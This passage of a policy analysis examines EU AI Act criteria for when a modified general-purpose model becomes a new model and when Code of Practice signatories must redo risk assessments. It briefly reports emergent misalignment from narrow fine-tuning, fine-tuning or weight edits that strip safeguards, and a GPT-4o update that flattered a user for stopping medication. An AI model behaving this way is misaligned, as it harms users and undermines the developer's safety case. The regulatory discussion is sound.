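| R1, reinforcement learning | about 41,000 | 1.5% |
| R1, fine-tuning data | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| R1-Zero and R1 together | about 147,000 | 5.3% |

Against V3's pre-training alone, which took 2,664,000 chip-hours, the combined share is 5.5%.

Under the hardware formula in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the number of operations in a training run depends on how fully the chips are used as well as on chip-hours. To reach a third of V3's compute, DeepSeek would have had to use its chips more than six times as fully for R1 as for V3. R1's compute is more likely to be below 5.3% of V3's than above it, because generating text token by token usually leaves chips partly idle.

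AIME is only one test, and R1-Zero did not improve at everything. It mixed English and Chinese in its answers and scored only 46.6% on a test of following instructions. R1 improved little on V3 in software engineering, but the finished V3 chat model is a poor baseline because DeepSeek had already trained it on reasoning taken from the R1 series. The rise from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME does not have this problem because it compares the base model with the same model after reinforcement learning.

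DeepSeek says so little compute had such an effect because the pre-trained model already had considerable potential for complex reasoning, which hard questions, a reliable checker and enough reinforcement learning brought out. If so, the compute used for a modification shows how much training it took to bring an ability out, which may have little to do with how large the ability is. DeepSeek also warns that if someone bypasses R1's safeguards, the model's stronger reasoning can make a dangerous plan more workable.

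If another company had done this work on V3's published weights, it would have stayed far below the one-third criterion. V3 also appears to be below the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The Commission's approximation for language models gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, based on the 37 billion parameters V3 uses for each token and its 14.8 trillion training tokens. The compute figures alone would therefore not create a legal presumption that the company is a new provider or that the model has systemic risk.

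Other developers have used a larger share of their compute for post-training. *The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2025) cites an estimate that post-training may have accounted for 40% of all the compute used for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. That would be two thirds of the compute used before post-training, twice what the criterion requires. A modifier that used the same share would count as a provider, while one that used DeepSeek's share would not, even if their models had improved equally.

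A downstream company can also do more to a model before it meets the criterion if the original training was less efficient. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek's V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million chip-hours to reach comparable or worse results. The paper notes that some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, and the two companies used different chips. But if the figures are roughly right, a company could use as many chip-hours to modify Llama as DeepSeek used for all of V3, and this would still be only 9% of Llama's original total.

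### Small amounts of data, large changes in behaviour

Fine-tuning can have large effects with far less compute than DeepSeek used for reinforcement learning. One stage of R1's development used about 805,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, for a total of 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.03% of the number used to train V3. The version before DeepSeek introduced this data scored 25.6% on Aider-Polyglot, a programming benchmark, and the version after scored 44.8%. DeepSeek attributes the improvement to the added data, which included software engineering examples.

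Changing a model's propensities can take even less compute. In experiments on emergent misalignment, fine-tuning models on a few thousand examples of one narrow kind made them behave badly on subjects the examples did not cover. Hacker and Holweg cite this research to argue against any rule based only on dataset size or the number of parameters changed.

Fine-tuning can take very little compute. If a company fine-tunes V3 for one pass over 5,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, it uses 5 million tokens. A third of V3's original training data is about 4.9 trillion tokens, roughly a million times as much. A bank that fine-tunes the model on 5,000 good answers to customers' questions uses the same compute as someone who fine-tunes it on 5,000 examples that make it behave badly. No compute threshold could distinguish the two, because the difference is in the data.

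Light fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards, intentionally or not. DeepSeek acknowledges that anyone who fine-tunes a public model could compromise its built-in protections. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) point out more generally, in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, that adding a skill or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing it. A proxy such as compute should therefore account for whether a change adds or removes skills or knowledge, which the one-third criterion does not do.

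### Gains without any training

A model can perform better without further training if it uses more compute to answer each question. DeepSeek tested R1-Zero with self-consistency, in which the model answers the same question several times and its most common answer is taken as final. With 16 attempts per question, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 77.9% to 86.7%, so it got about 40% fewer questions wrong.

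Pistillo and Villalobos estimate how far developers can replace training compute with inference compute, which is the compute a model uses to answer. Increasing inference compute by a factor of 100 to 1,000 above the most efficient level usually lets a developer reach the same performance with about 100 times less training compute. For mathematics and programming, they estimate a reduction by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but only with 100,000 to a million times as much inference compute. These are rough figures from early 2025, taken from experiments that were not designed to measure the trade-off, and the trade-off holds only within limits. Even so, the one-third criterion concerns only a 1.33-fold increase in training compute. Someone with a lot of inference compute could get an improvement equivalent to a much larger increase without training the model further.

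Reinforcement learning and inference compute also increase each other's effects. R1-Zero produced longer chains of reasoning as training continued. After 8,200 steps, DeepSeek raised the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both answer length and scores jumped. Testing such a model with a small thinking budget would underestimate what it could do with a large one. In the hypothetical June update, the tenfold increase in the thinking budget may therefore matter more because the developer has also trained the model further.

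The effect of tools and scaffolding is harder to express as one number because it depends on the task. R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator. DeepSeek expected that tools, including ones for checking results in the physical world, would greatly expand what reasoning models could do. Pistillo and Villalobos list scaffolding among the techniques that improve a trained model but are not yet covered by their estimates.

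Hacker and Holweg give an example in which the information a model can access matters more than any gain in its ability. In retrieval-augmented generation, software looks up relevant documents and passes them to the model along with the user's question. Connecting a model to a company's ordinary archive rarely creates a serious new risk, but connecting the same model to the files of a nuclear oversight agency may, even though neither change uses any training compute.

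### Measuring the change in behaviour

In a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose comparing what a model does before and after a modification. They wrote it as part of a group of 15 outside experts who also gave input on the guidelines, and it does not represent the Commission's position. They argue that the test for a new model should be the same however the modification came about, whether the provider made it before a new release or the model changed by learning from its users. The Commission's final rule, by contrast, treats the original provider and a downstream modifier differently.

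**Capability profiles.** The method they prefer gives each model a level in each of four cognitive domains, based on how difficult the tasks are that it can solve. The distance between the two profiles then measures the change. They consider two ways to calculate it:

- The L1 distance adds up the differences in all the domains, ignoring whether each is a gain or a loss.
- The maximum difference, also called the Chebyshev distance, keeps only the largest one.

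Suppose the original model has levels of 3, 2, 4 and 2 in four domains. One modification raises the first and third domains by half a level, giving 3.5, 2, 4.5 and 2. A later modification does the same for the other two, giving 3.5, 2.5, 4.5 and 2.5.

| Comparison | L1 distance | Maximum difference |
|---|---|---|
| Original and first modification | 1 | 0.5 |
| First and second modification | 1 | 0.5 |
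| Original and second modification | 2 | 0.5 |

Measured by the maximum difference, the model is no further from the original after both modifications than after one, although it has improved in every domain. The L1 distances of the separate modifications add up to the total distance from the original, as long as the modifications affect different domains or move a domain in the same direction. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the L1 distance for this reason and because it takes all the capabilities into account. The Commission has left open whether to count successive small modifications together, and the L1 distance would help with that question.

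However, the L1 distance could understate the risk from a large jump in one dangerous ability. If a modification raises a single domain by a full level, the L1 distance is 1, half that of the model that gained half a level in all four domains, even though the larger jump could matter more. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that the maximum difference is useful for checking that no single capability has changed too much. A regulator concerned with systemic risk could reasonably use both measures, and would probably need narrower categories than four cognitive domains.

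**Agreement between answers.** Their other method compares how the two models answer individual multiple-choice questions. It uses a score called Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement, or CAPA, which Goel and colleagues introduced in 2025. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so CAPA subtracts the agreement that one would expect from independent models of the same accuracy:

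CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than between independent models, and negative scores mean less. The expected agreement is

p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) ÷ (number of options − 1),

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right answer. The first part is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both choose the same wrong answer. (If the questions have different numbers of options, the calculation uses an average.)

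In a simplified version of CAPA, which looks only at the final answers, p₁ and p₂ are the shares of questions that the two models get right. Suppose that the original and the modified model each answer 80 out of 100 four-option questions correctly. Both are right on 70 questions and both are wrong on 10, including 4 on which they give the same wrong answer. The observed agreement is therefore 0.74. If the models were independent, the expected agreement would be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3, or about 0.653. CAPA is (0.74 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.25, which means that the models are only a quarter of the way from independence to perfect agreement, even though they are equally accurate.

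The full version of CAPA uses the probability that each model gives to every option. To calculate the observed agreement on a question, one multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products. This version uses more information, and Goel and colleagues found that it better predicted the effects of similarity, such as a model judging another's answers more leniently when the two are similar. But outsiders may be unable to get these probabilities for a closed model.

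Under the full version, a model can also score below 1 when compared with itself. If a model gives 70% to the right option and 10% to each of three wrong ones on every question, its observed agreement with itself is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1², or 0.52. The expected agreement is also 0.52, so CAPA is 0. A regulator setting a threshold would therefore have to compare the modified model's score with the score that the original gets against itself.

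### When the two measures disagree

The profile distance and CAPA can give opposite results. In the example of two models that each answered 80 questions correctly, CAPA was only 0.25. But if their correct answers were spread the same way across easy and hard questions, their capability profiles would be identical, so the profile distance would be zero.

Conversely, two models can look very similar by CAPA even when the modified one can solve a whole level of problems that the original could not. Suppose that both models answer the same 60 easy questions correctly and give identical wrong answers to 30 very hard ones, but only the modified model solves another 10 of medium difficulty. The observed agreement is 0.90, the expected agreement is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 ÷ 3, or 0.46, and CAPA is about 0.81.

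Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by the wide range of tasks they can perform. Profiles predict performance on unfamiliar tasks, and a regulator could reuse the tests from a related proposal on how to decide whether a model is general-purpose. CAPA depends more on the choice of questions, which makes it less suitable for judging a model as a whole but lets a regulator look for changes in one field.

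Neither method measures risk. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that a model's capabilities may stay the same while its propensities, and therefore its risks, change. They suggest adding a profile of propensities but leave this for future work. Without it, their preferred method could miss emergent misalignment, since a model can become more prone to cause harm without becoming better or worse at solving problems. A CAPA test would detect the change only if the model's answers to the test questions revealed it.

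Their method would also leave out some changes that use no training compute. They classify prompting, scaffolding, tool use and new ways of sampling answers as changes to the system around the model, even when they improve performance. In the June update, the further training would count as a modification to the model, including any training that taught the model to use the browser, but the browser itself and the larger thinking budget would not.

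### Why the study sets no threshold

For either measure, someone still has to decide how large a difference makes a new model. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that no objective answer exists. They leave the threshold to policymakers, who would need data on how many modified models each option would cover. The threshold can't be zero, because even an unmodified model may give different answers to the same question.

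Testing every modified model would also be a burden, so the study considers proxies that take less work: compute, money spent, the amount and variety of data, and the strength of the modification, such as the number of parameters changed. It finds that none of them can serve as a proxy for behaviour without experiments, because methods differ in efficiency. Low-rank adaptation, for example, trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model and costs much less than full fine-tuning. In the study's classification, compute does not apply to quantisation, where the right proxy is the number of bits that remain for each weight.

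The paper's protocol for testing a proxy covers one type of modification at a time. For quantisation, researchers would take several models and reduce each to 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight. They would then measure each version's capability profile and its distance from the original. If the number of bits reliably predicted that distance, a regulator could convert a behavioural threshold into a number of bits. Otherwise, it would have to keep testing the models directly. The paper suggests starting with a few popular methods, since these probably account for most modified models.

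Nobody appears to have done this for the one-third criterion. In its guidelines, the Commission expects a modification of this size to change a model significantly, but it cites no experiment. The expectation is plausible for modifications above the threshold, but the Commission offers much less support for treating those below it as insignificant.

The study also casts doubt on the Commission's implied assumption that an original provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that limits in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that anyone will develop one soon. A provider may therefore be unable to predict how its model will behave after fine-tuning, even though it can predict that someone will fine-tune it.

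### Judging modifications by type and consequence

Hacker, who works on law, and Holweg, who works on operations management, propose keeping the compute threshold and adding a second test. A company would become a provider if it used more than a third of the original compute, or if a structured review found that its modification created a major risk. They call this review "consequence scanning" and take it from methods engineers use to rank possible failures by severity, likelihood and how hard they are to detect. Their article responds to the April 2025 draft of the guidelines, but the proposal would work equally well with the final version.

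They considered two simpler options. One would treat all fine-tuning as substantial until tests showed otherwise, which they thought would be too burdensome for small companies. The other would rely on compute alone, which would miss changes such as emergent misalignment.

Applying both tests gives a starting point for each type of modification:

| Modification | Usual result | What could change the result |
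|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from documents | Insubstantial | Documents that could contribute to a catastrophe |
| System prompts and customised chatbots | Insubstantial | Instructions to deceive or to produce hate speech |
| Light fine-tuning | Insubstantial | Biased data, or data that contradicts safety constraints |
| Extensive fine-tuning, or reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback | Substantial | Strong evidence that the risks have not increased |
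| Changes to the weights that remove refusals | Substantial | A review that finds no major increase in risk |
| Distillation | New model | – |

This is more lenient towards fine-tuning than the summary by Endal and colleagues suggests, since light fine-tuning counts as substantial only if the review finds a major risk. It is stricter than the Commission about distillation, since the Commission might treat a provider's distillation of its own model as part of the original model's lifecycle.

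Hacker and Holweg would also match the duties to the type of risk. In one of their examples, a company fine-tunes a model on news reports, and the model then falsely accuses a person of a crime. Because a review of the data would have revealed the danger, they would give the company the ordinary duties of a provider even if it used very little compute. They would add the systemic-risk duties only if the modification affected a systemic risk. If a retrieval system gives workers outdated instructions for a machine, Hacker and Holweg would leave the matter to liability law and the rules for high-risk systems, because the fault lies in the choice of documents and not in the model.

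The proposal would cover the hard cases that compute misses, but it would be less certain to apply. What counts as a "major risk" is open to dispute, and the company that carries out the review has a reason not to find one. Emergent misalignment is a further problem, because a reviewer who looked only at a narrow set of training examples might not predict how they would affect the model's behaviour elsewhere. To catch such cases, companies would sometimes have to test the modified model, which is the burden that Hacker and Holweg hoped to limit.

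### The Commission's answer

The Commission's guidelines partly allow for this criticism, because the one-third fraction is only indicative and a modification below it can still count as significant. But this flexibility may help little in practice, because compute is the only indicator the Commission gives. A company whose modification falls below a third has no guidance on which tests to run or how large a change in the results would be significant. The Commission could provide some of this guidance without changing the legal test, for example by naming kinds of fine-tuning data that should lead to a closer look.

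The Commission also defends the criterion as primarily forward-looking. This has some support, since the estimate for o1 suggests that post-training on this scale is already possible. But it answers only the objection that hardly anyone meets the criterion today. Larger compute budgets do not resolve the other criticism, based on DeepSeek's results and emergent misalignment, that small modifications can have large effects.

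Lowering the fraction would not solve the problem either. The 15% threshold that Pistillo and Villalobos suggested for US rules would still not cover a modification like R1. A 3% threshold would, but it would also cover harmless training on the same scale, and it would still be tens of thousands of times too high to cover fine-tuning on a few thousand examples.

The Commission has committed to reviewing the guidelines when experience with them, enforcement, court rulings or changes in technology make this necessary, and it may then amend or withdraw them. It has invited providers, researchers and civil society to contribute. Experiments like those Pacchiardi and colleagues describe could show for which types of modification compute is a usable proxy for changes in risk, and for which the Commission needs a different one.

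## When must a developer redo its assessment under the EU Code of Practice?

A developer that has signed the Code of Practice must redo its assessment when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case for calling the model's risks acceptable. Unlike the Commission's criterion for downstream modifiers, this test does not depend on training compute, so a new tool or a larger thinking budget can meet it as easily as further training. The developer decides whether the test is met, and the answer often depends on words such as "material" and "minor", which the Code does not define.

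*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, combines frequent, lighter tests with a thorough assessment at longer intervals. The developer uses the lighter tests partly to find out when it needs a thorough assessment.

### Lighter-touch evaluations and their trigger points

Under Measure 1.2, the developer must run "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout the model's life, at trigger points that it chooses. The Code suggests six ways of defining a trigger point, which a developer might use like this:

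- **Time:** every three months
- **Training compute:** each time the total doubles
- **Development stage:** at the end of each round of reinforcement learning
- **User access:** before the model goes from vetted testers to the public
- **Inference compute:** before an increase in the thinking budget
- **Affordances:** before the model gets a browser

The developer does not have to use all six. It must describe and justify its choice in its Safety and Security Framework, the document that explains how it manages systemic risk. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the Framework within five business days of approving it. The trigger points must also be "appropriate", which the Code's glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A developer that changed its model every month but tested it once a year would have trouble justifying that schedule.

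A lighter-touch evaluation can be an automated benchmark that runs overnight. It does not have to meet the standards in Appendix 3, which apply to evaluations in a full assessment. Those standards require serious attempts to draw out everything the model can do, for instance by fine-tuning it or giving it better scaffolding. They also normally require independent external evaluators.

Reaching a trigger point does not by itself require a full assessment. The developer considers the results of its lighter tests together with reports of serious incidents and what it has learned from monitoring the model in use. It then decides whether to look more closely at one risk or to do the full assessment. For the hypothetical June update, a benchmark run without the browser, or with the old thinking budget, could miss most of the combined effect and give the developer no reason to look further. In a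 full assessment, the developer would have to match the tools and scaffolding it expects people to use with the model, but the Code has no such rule for the lighter tests.

Monitoring after release can reveal changes that the developer did not make, such as better scaffolding written by outsiders. The Code's suggested methods include collecting user feedback, searching public forums for patterns of misuse and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the AI Office discussed such monitoring with signatories in July 2026 and explained how data on real use can complement tests done before release.

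### What the developer has to justify

In a full assessment, the developer identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. The assessment always covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each of these, the developer defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached.

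The developer must also leave a safety margin that allows for possible gains in capability after the assessment. If the developer intends to keep training its model, a narrow margin makes the March release easier to justify and lets it happen sooner, but a fairly small later change may then undermine the justification and require a reassessment.

The results go into the Model Report, which the developer gives to the AI Office. Under Measure 7.2, the report must contain a detailed justification for accepting the risks and the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. In March, for example, the developer might have argued that the risk of cyberattacks was acceptable because the model could not reach the internet, failed at multi-stage attacks and ran behind a filter for hacking requests. That justification would no longer hold if the model got internet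 access, started to succeed at such attacks or ran without an effective filter. The June update would meet the first condition as soon as the developer connected the browser.

These conditions could be the most precise trigger in the Code, because the developer writes them before it has a particular update to defend. But the Code does not require them to be numerical, and a vague condition such as "if the model becomes much more capable" would add almost nothing to the general test.

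The developer must also outline in the Model Report how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, and how future versions may differ in capabilities and propensities. Announcing a change there does not exempt it, whereas the provider of a high-risk system can plan for changes in advance. A signatory that mentioned the browser in its March report would still have to ask whether adding it undermined the justification. It would be in a much better position if it had tested the model with a browser in March. The rule on matching expected use requires such testing for planned integrations.

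### Five grounds for a new assessment

Measure 7.6 requires the developer to update the Model Report, on the basis of a full assessment, when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has failed in some material respect. Samwald and colleagues give five examples of such grounds:

1. One of the conditions that the developer listed in the report has occurred.
2. The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially, or will do so.
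3. The way people use the model, or build it into AI systems, has changed materially, or will do so.
4. The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
5. Other developments suggest that the assessment is materially inaccurate. For instance, researchers may have found much better evaluation methods, or reasons to doubt that the developer's tests predict behaviour outside the laboratory.

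A developer may have to redo its assessment even without proof that the risk has increased. An unexpected jump in the results of a lighter-touch test could be enough. The Code's criterion also compares the model with the justification in the latest report, so a developer should add up all the changes since then. If it has made five small updates since a report in March, it should consider whether they are material together, not only whether the fifth is material compared with the fourth.

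Weakening safeguards is probably a reason to redo the assessment, although none of the five examples mentions it. The list is not exhaustive, and removing the filter would directly undermine the March justification, which relied on it. Elsewhere, the Code gives less effective safeguards as an example of a reason to review the whole Framework, so the drafters are unlikely to have meant to exclude them here. Publishing the weights is probably also a reason to redo the assessment, because the Code lists release strategies together with affordances as possible sources of systemic risk.

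### Further training, new tools and more thinking time

A developer's own updates most often fall under the second ground. The Code gives three examples of what may change a model's capabilities, propensities or affordances: further post-training, access to additional tools and more inference compute.

**Further post-training** can change capabilities a great deal at little cost. A gain as large as DeepSeek's with R1-Zero would be a material change on almost any reading. A change in propensities is easier to overlook. The Future Society's *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* describes an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. When a user said they had stopped taking their medication, the model replied that it was proud of them. An ordinary test of knowledge or programming would not have detected this. Whether such a change is material under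 the Code depends on its connection to a systemic risk, which is plausible here because the Code mentions risks to public mental health.

Additional tools change what the model can affect. A calculator rarely matters, but a browser and a program for running code matter much more if the model is already good at finding weaknesses in software, because it can then look for vulnerable computers and try out an attack.

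**More inference compute** matters most if the developer tested the model only at its default setting. Under the Code, an assessment should already cover the computing power people can reasonably be expected to use. If the developer had tested the March model with ten times the default thinking budget, that part of the justification might still hold after the June increase.

It is less clear whether a material change unrelated to systemic risk is enough on its own. Suppose an update makes a model much better at translating poetry. Read literally, the second ground covers this update, because the Code lists a material change in capabilities as an example of a reason to doubt the justification. But the Code must also be interpreted in light of its objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and a full assessment of improved poetry translation would do little to further that objective.

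The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets Commitment 8, on who within a company is responsible for managing risk, by considering the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text, the purpose and proportionality. The same methods, applied to Measure 7.6, would probably require a developer to redo its assessment only when a change bears on systemic risk, but the developer would need a reason to conclude that a change does not. Better translation, for instance, could make manipulation easier in languages the developer never tested.

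The choice of reading affects many updates. The Future Society analysed 143 changelogs that Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI published between October 2023 and January 2025. It found that 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk, while 4.8% focused on improving safety and security. The 61.1% figure is best treated as an upper limit on the share that would require a new assessment under the Code, because it includes updates that only extended a model's reach, such as Google's release of a Gemini app for iPhones.

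The Future Society proposes requiring a comprehensive assessment when an update expands a model's capabilities, adds features or brings the model to new platforms. Minor improvements would need a simplified assessment or none. Developers could apply this rule more predictably than Measure 7.6, but they would also have to do comprehensive assessments for some new features that don't affect systemic risk.

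### When the new assessment has to be ready

The deadline depends on whether the developer made the change deliberately and released it.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Assessing a deliberate change that requires an update and that the developer will release on the EU market | Before release |
| Updating the report for any other reason, such as an incident | Within a reasonable time after the developer becomes aware of the reason |
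| Giving the AI Office the updated report | Within five business days of the developer's final approval |
| Giving it to the AI Office late, with an interim report | Up to 15 business days later |

The rule on deliberate changes prevents a developer from releasing the June update first and assessing it over the summer. But the rule applies only to changes that require an update to the Model Report, so the developer has to decide before release whether the change is material, often based on the lighter tests. Connecting a tool to the model is the customer's change rather than a deliberate change by the developer, so the "reasonable time" rule would normally apply. The Code does not specify how long a reasonable time is.

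Assessing a change before release can take several weeks, since under the Code at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. To release the June update at the end of the month, the developer would have to finish training by about the end of May, unless it could reuse earlier evaluations.

The AI Office does not have to approve the update. The developer approves the report through its own procedures and then has five business days to send it to the AI Office, so people could be using the changed model for a week before the report arrives. The developer can take up to 15 more business days only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. It must also immediately supply an interim report containing the justification and any information about material changes in the wider risk landscape. Together, the two periods seem to allow four weeks between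 approval and the full report.

Each updated report needs a version number, a date, and a changelog that explains how and why the developer changed the report. The changelog covers only the report, so it need not mention model updates that the developer considered immaterial. Some of these updates would still appear in the next report, which must describe the versions on the market and how their risks and safeguards differ. Signatories must also keep track of key decisions in their risk assessments, which would seem to include a decision not to reassess a changed model, so that they can show them to the AI Office on request. Mätzler reports that the AI Office's first requests for information included extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk.

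For a developer's most capable models, the Code also requires the developer to carry out the full assessment and update the report at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances "have not changed" since the last assessment. The exception omits the word "materially", so a developer that made several small updates could not rely on it, even if none of them required a new assessment. The developer could still avoid the six-monthly update if it was due to release a more capable model within a month, or if the existing model qualified as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk the developer had identified.

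### Reusing parts of an earlier assessment

Measure 1.2 lets a developer doing a full assessment keep the parts of the model's previous assessments that are "still appropriate". After the June update, the developer could probably reuse its account of how it protects the weights from theft and its research into who might want to misuse the model. It would need new results for cyberattacks, since all three changes affect them. It is less certain whether the developer could reuse the biological test results. If those tests consisted only of questions that the model answered from memory, the developer should repeat them with the browser and the larger thinking budget.

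The developer must also decide which versions of the model to assess. In the Code's glossary, versions of one model can differ in their fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. For risk assessment, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the systemic risk. These include the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any that people use widely. If a developer added a browser only to its most expensive subscription, it could not leave that version out on the grounds that most customers used another one.

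In the Code's comparisons between models, however, "model" means a single version, so a developer can compare the June version with the March version even though both are legally the same model.

### Similarly safe or safer models

Appendix 2 relies on such comparisons. It lets a developer do less for a model that adds no material risk over one it has already assessed. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos describes this as one of the provisions that keep the Code focused on the frontier. A small, cheap model from a new pre-training run is a typical candidate, because it always needs an assessment before release but may be weaker than everything its developer already sells.

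Appendix 2 is less useful for updates. Measure 7.6 does not require a new assessment if an update changes nothing material, and the model no longer qualifies under Appendix 2 if an update materially increases the risk. Appendix 2 therefore helps only with updates that change the model substantially without making it more dangerous, and with the six-monthly assessments of models that have changed only slightly.

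The developer makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk. It begins with a safe reference model, which must meet three conditions:

- The developer released the model before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025, or completed a full assessment that found its risks acceptable and gave the AI Office the Model Report.
- The developer knows enough about the model's architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models. For another company's model, the same assumption applies only if the developer has all the information it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
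- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

A weakness of the first condition is that a model released in June 2025 can serve as a reference even if nobody ever assessed it to the Code's standard. The third condition excludes such a model only if there is some sign of a problem, and there may be no sign because the model was poorly assessed.

The new model or version must then meet three conditions when compared with the reference. The developer must not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the harm could occur. The model's scores on relevant, light-weight benchmarks must all be no higher than the reference's, "within a negligible margin of error", although the developer may disregard minor capability increases that do not materially increase the risk. The two must also have no known differences, for instance in their tools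 or safeguards, that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk.

A model that passes needs no independent external evaluators for that risk, before release or during later monitoring. The developer need not publish a summary of the Model Report, and it need not make the six-monthly update if the model passes for every identified risk. The developer must still identify the model's risks, run the benchmarks and give the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the comparison.

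The Code appears to prevent a developer from using each new version as the reference for the next, which would let many minor increases in risk add up to a large one. A version can become a reference only after a full assessment, and the Code describes the parts that a similarly safe model skips as "exempted" or "reduced" parts of that assessment. A version that relied on the exemptions would therefore not have completed the full assessment, so the developer would have to keep comparing later versions with the original reference.

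If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or to complete everything it had skipped. That is a long time if the reference turned out to be dangerous, but the developer may have to act sooner under Measure 7.6. One of the measure's five grounds is a serious incident involving a "similar model", which the glossary defines to include safe reference models. An incident with the reference would therefore oblige the developer to reconsider the models that depend on it within a reasonable time.

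### Writing the triggers down

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, has drafted a framework that developers can copy and adapt. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is based mainly on the Code. METR does not present it as an ideal framework and does not claim that it would reduce risks to an acceptable level. It calls for lighter-touch evaluations:

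- at each doubling of effective compute (usually, training compute adjusted for better training methods)
- after each phase of post-training
- before more teams get access to the model
- before the model gets new tools or other abilities
- before the developer uses the model for significant internal operations
- when the model shows new capabilities on benchmarks

A change that does not meet one kind of trigger may meet another. Training like DeepSeek's for R1 would fall far short of a doubling, but it would count as a phase of post-training. The browser in the June update would count as a new tool. A larger thinking budget is not on the list, unless it counts as one of the "other abilities", so a developer that copied the draft would do well to add it. The developer should also make clear that the list still applies after release, because METR introduces it with the words "during development",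 whereas the Code requires these tests throughout the model's life.

METR revised the draft between August and November 2025, and some of the changes made it stricter. The August draft gave the trigger points as examples ("such as"), while the November draft committed the developer to them ("including"). The August draft also let a developer run lighter-touch evaluations on a similarly safe model instead of following the usual process. The November draft listed those evaluations among the things the developer must still do. It also let the developer publish less only about the particular risks for which it has shown that the model is similarly safe. The Code is less explicit about this limit.

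METR stays close to the Code's wording on the full assessment, which the developer would carry out whenever there were "material changes" to the model's capabilities, propensities, configurations or affordances, or to the assumptions behind its decision to accept the risks. METR does not define "material" either. It also leaves blank the developer's justification for its trigger points, which would explain why a doubling of compute is the right interval rather than a 50% increase.

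### The Code's wording applied to one upgrade

The June update is an easy case because it changes the model in three ways that all increase the risk of cyberattacks. The vague words matter more for a smaller upgrade. Suppose the developer has fully assessed the June version, which is now the safe reference model. In September, it trains the model a little more to improve its spreadsheet work and raises the thinking budget by a quarter. The tools and filters stay the same. On a benchmark of 200 hacking tasks, the June version solves 84 (42%) and the September version solves 88 (44%).

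**"Negligible margin of error".** The difference of two percentage points could easily be chance. If the tasks are independent, its standard error is

√(0.42 × 0.58 ÷ 200 + 0.44 × 0.56 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.05,

or five percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the true difference therefore runs from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 12. The developer could argue that the September version is no better than the June version "within a margin of error". But the margin is hardly negligible if it could conceal a rise of 12 points.

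If any difference within the margin of error were acceptable, a developer could pass more easily by using a worse test. With only 50 tasks, the standard error would be about ten points, so even an apparent rise of 15 points would not be statistically significant. The better reading is that the margin itself must be small. Appendix 2 supports this, because it requires the developer to allow for measurement errors with a sufficiently wide safety margin, so uncertainty should count against the developer. However, reducing the standard error to one point would take about 4,900 tasks, which is a lot for a "light-weight" benchmark. The developer could use fewer tasks by comparing the two versions task by task and repeating each task several times.

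Some tolerance for higher scores is unavoidable. If two versions were equally capable, the new one would have about an even chance of scoring higher on any one benchmark. Across eight independent benchmarks, it would have only a 1 in 256 chance of scoring higher on none.

**"Minor increases".** A developer may disregard a small improvement, even one confirmed by a larger test, if it does not materially increase the systemic risk. That depends on how close the model already was to a dangerous level. METR's August 2025 draft gives an example of a risk tier for cyberattacks, which a model reaches when it can solve, half of the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. A cautious developer might treat the tier as reached at six hours. If an upgrade raises the length of the challenges that the model can solve from 4 hours to 4.3, the developer's conclusion stays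 the same. If the same 0.3-hour improvement takes the model from 5.8 hours to 6.1, the developer needs stronger safeguards.

A change can be material even if the model does not cross into a new tier. A model that went from one hour to 5.5 hours would still be below the developer's threshold, but it would have lost most of the margin that the original justification relied on.

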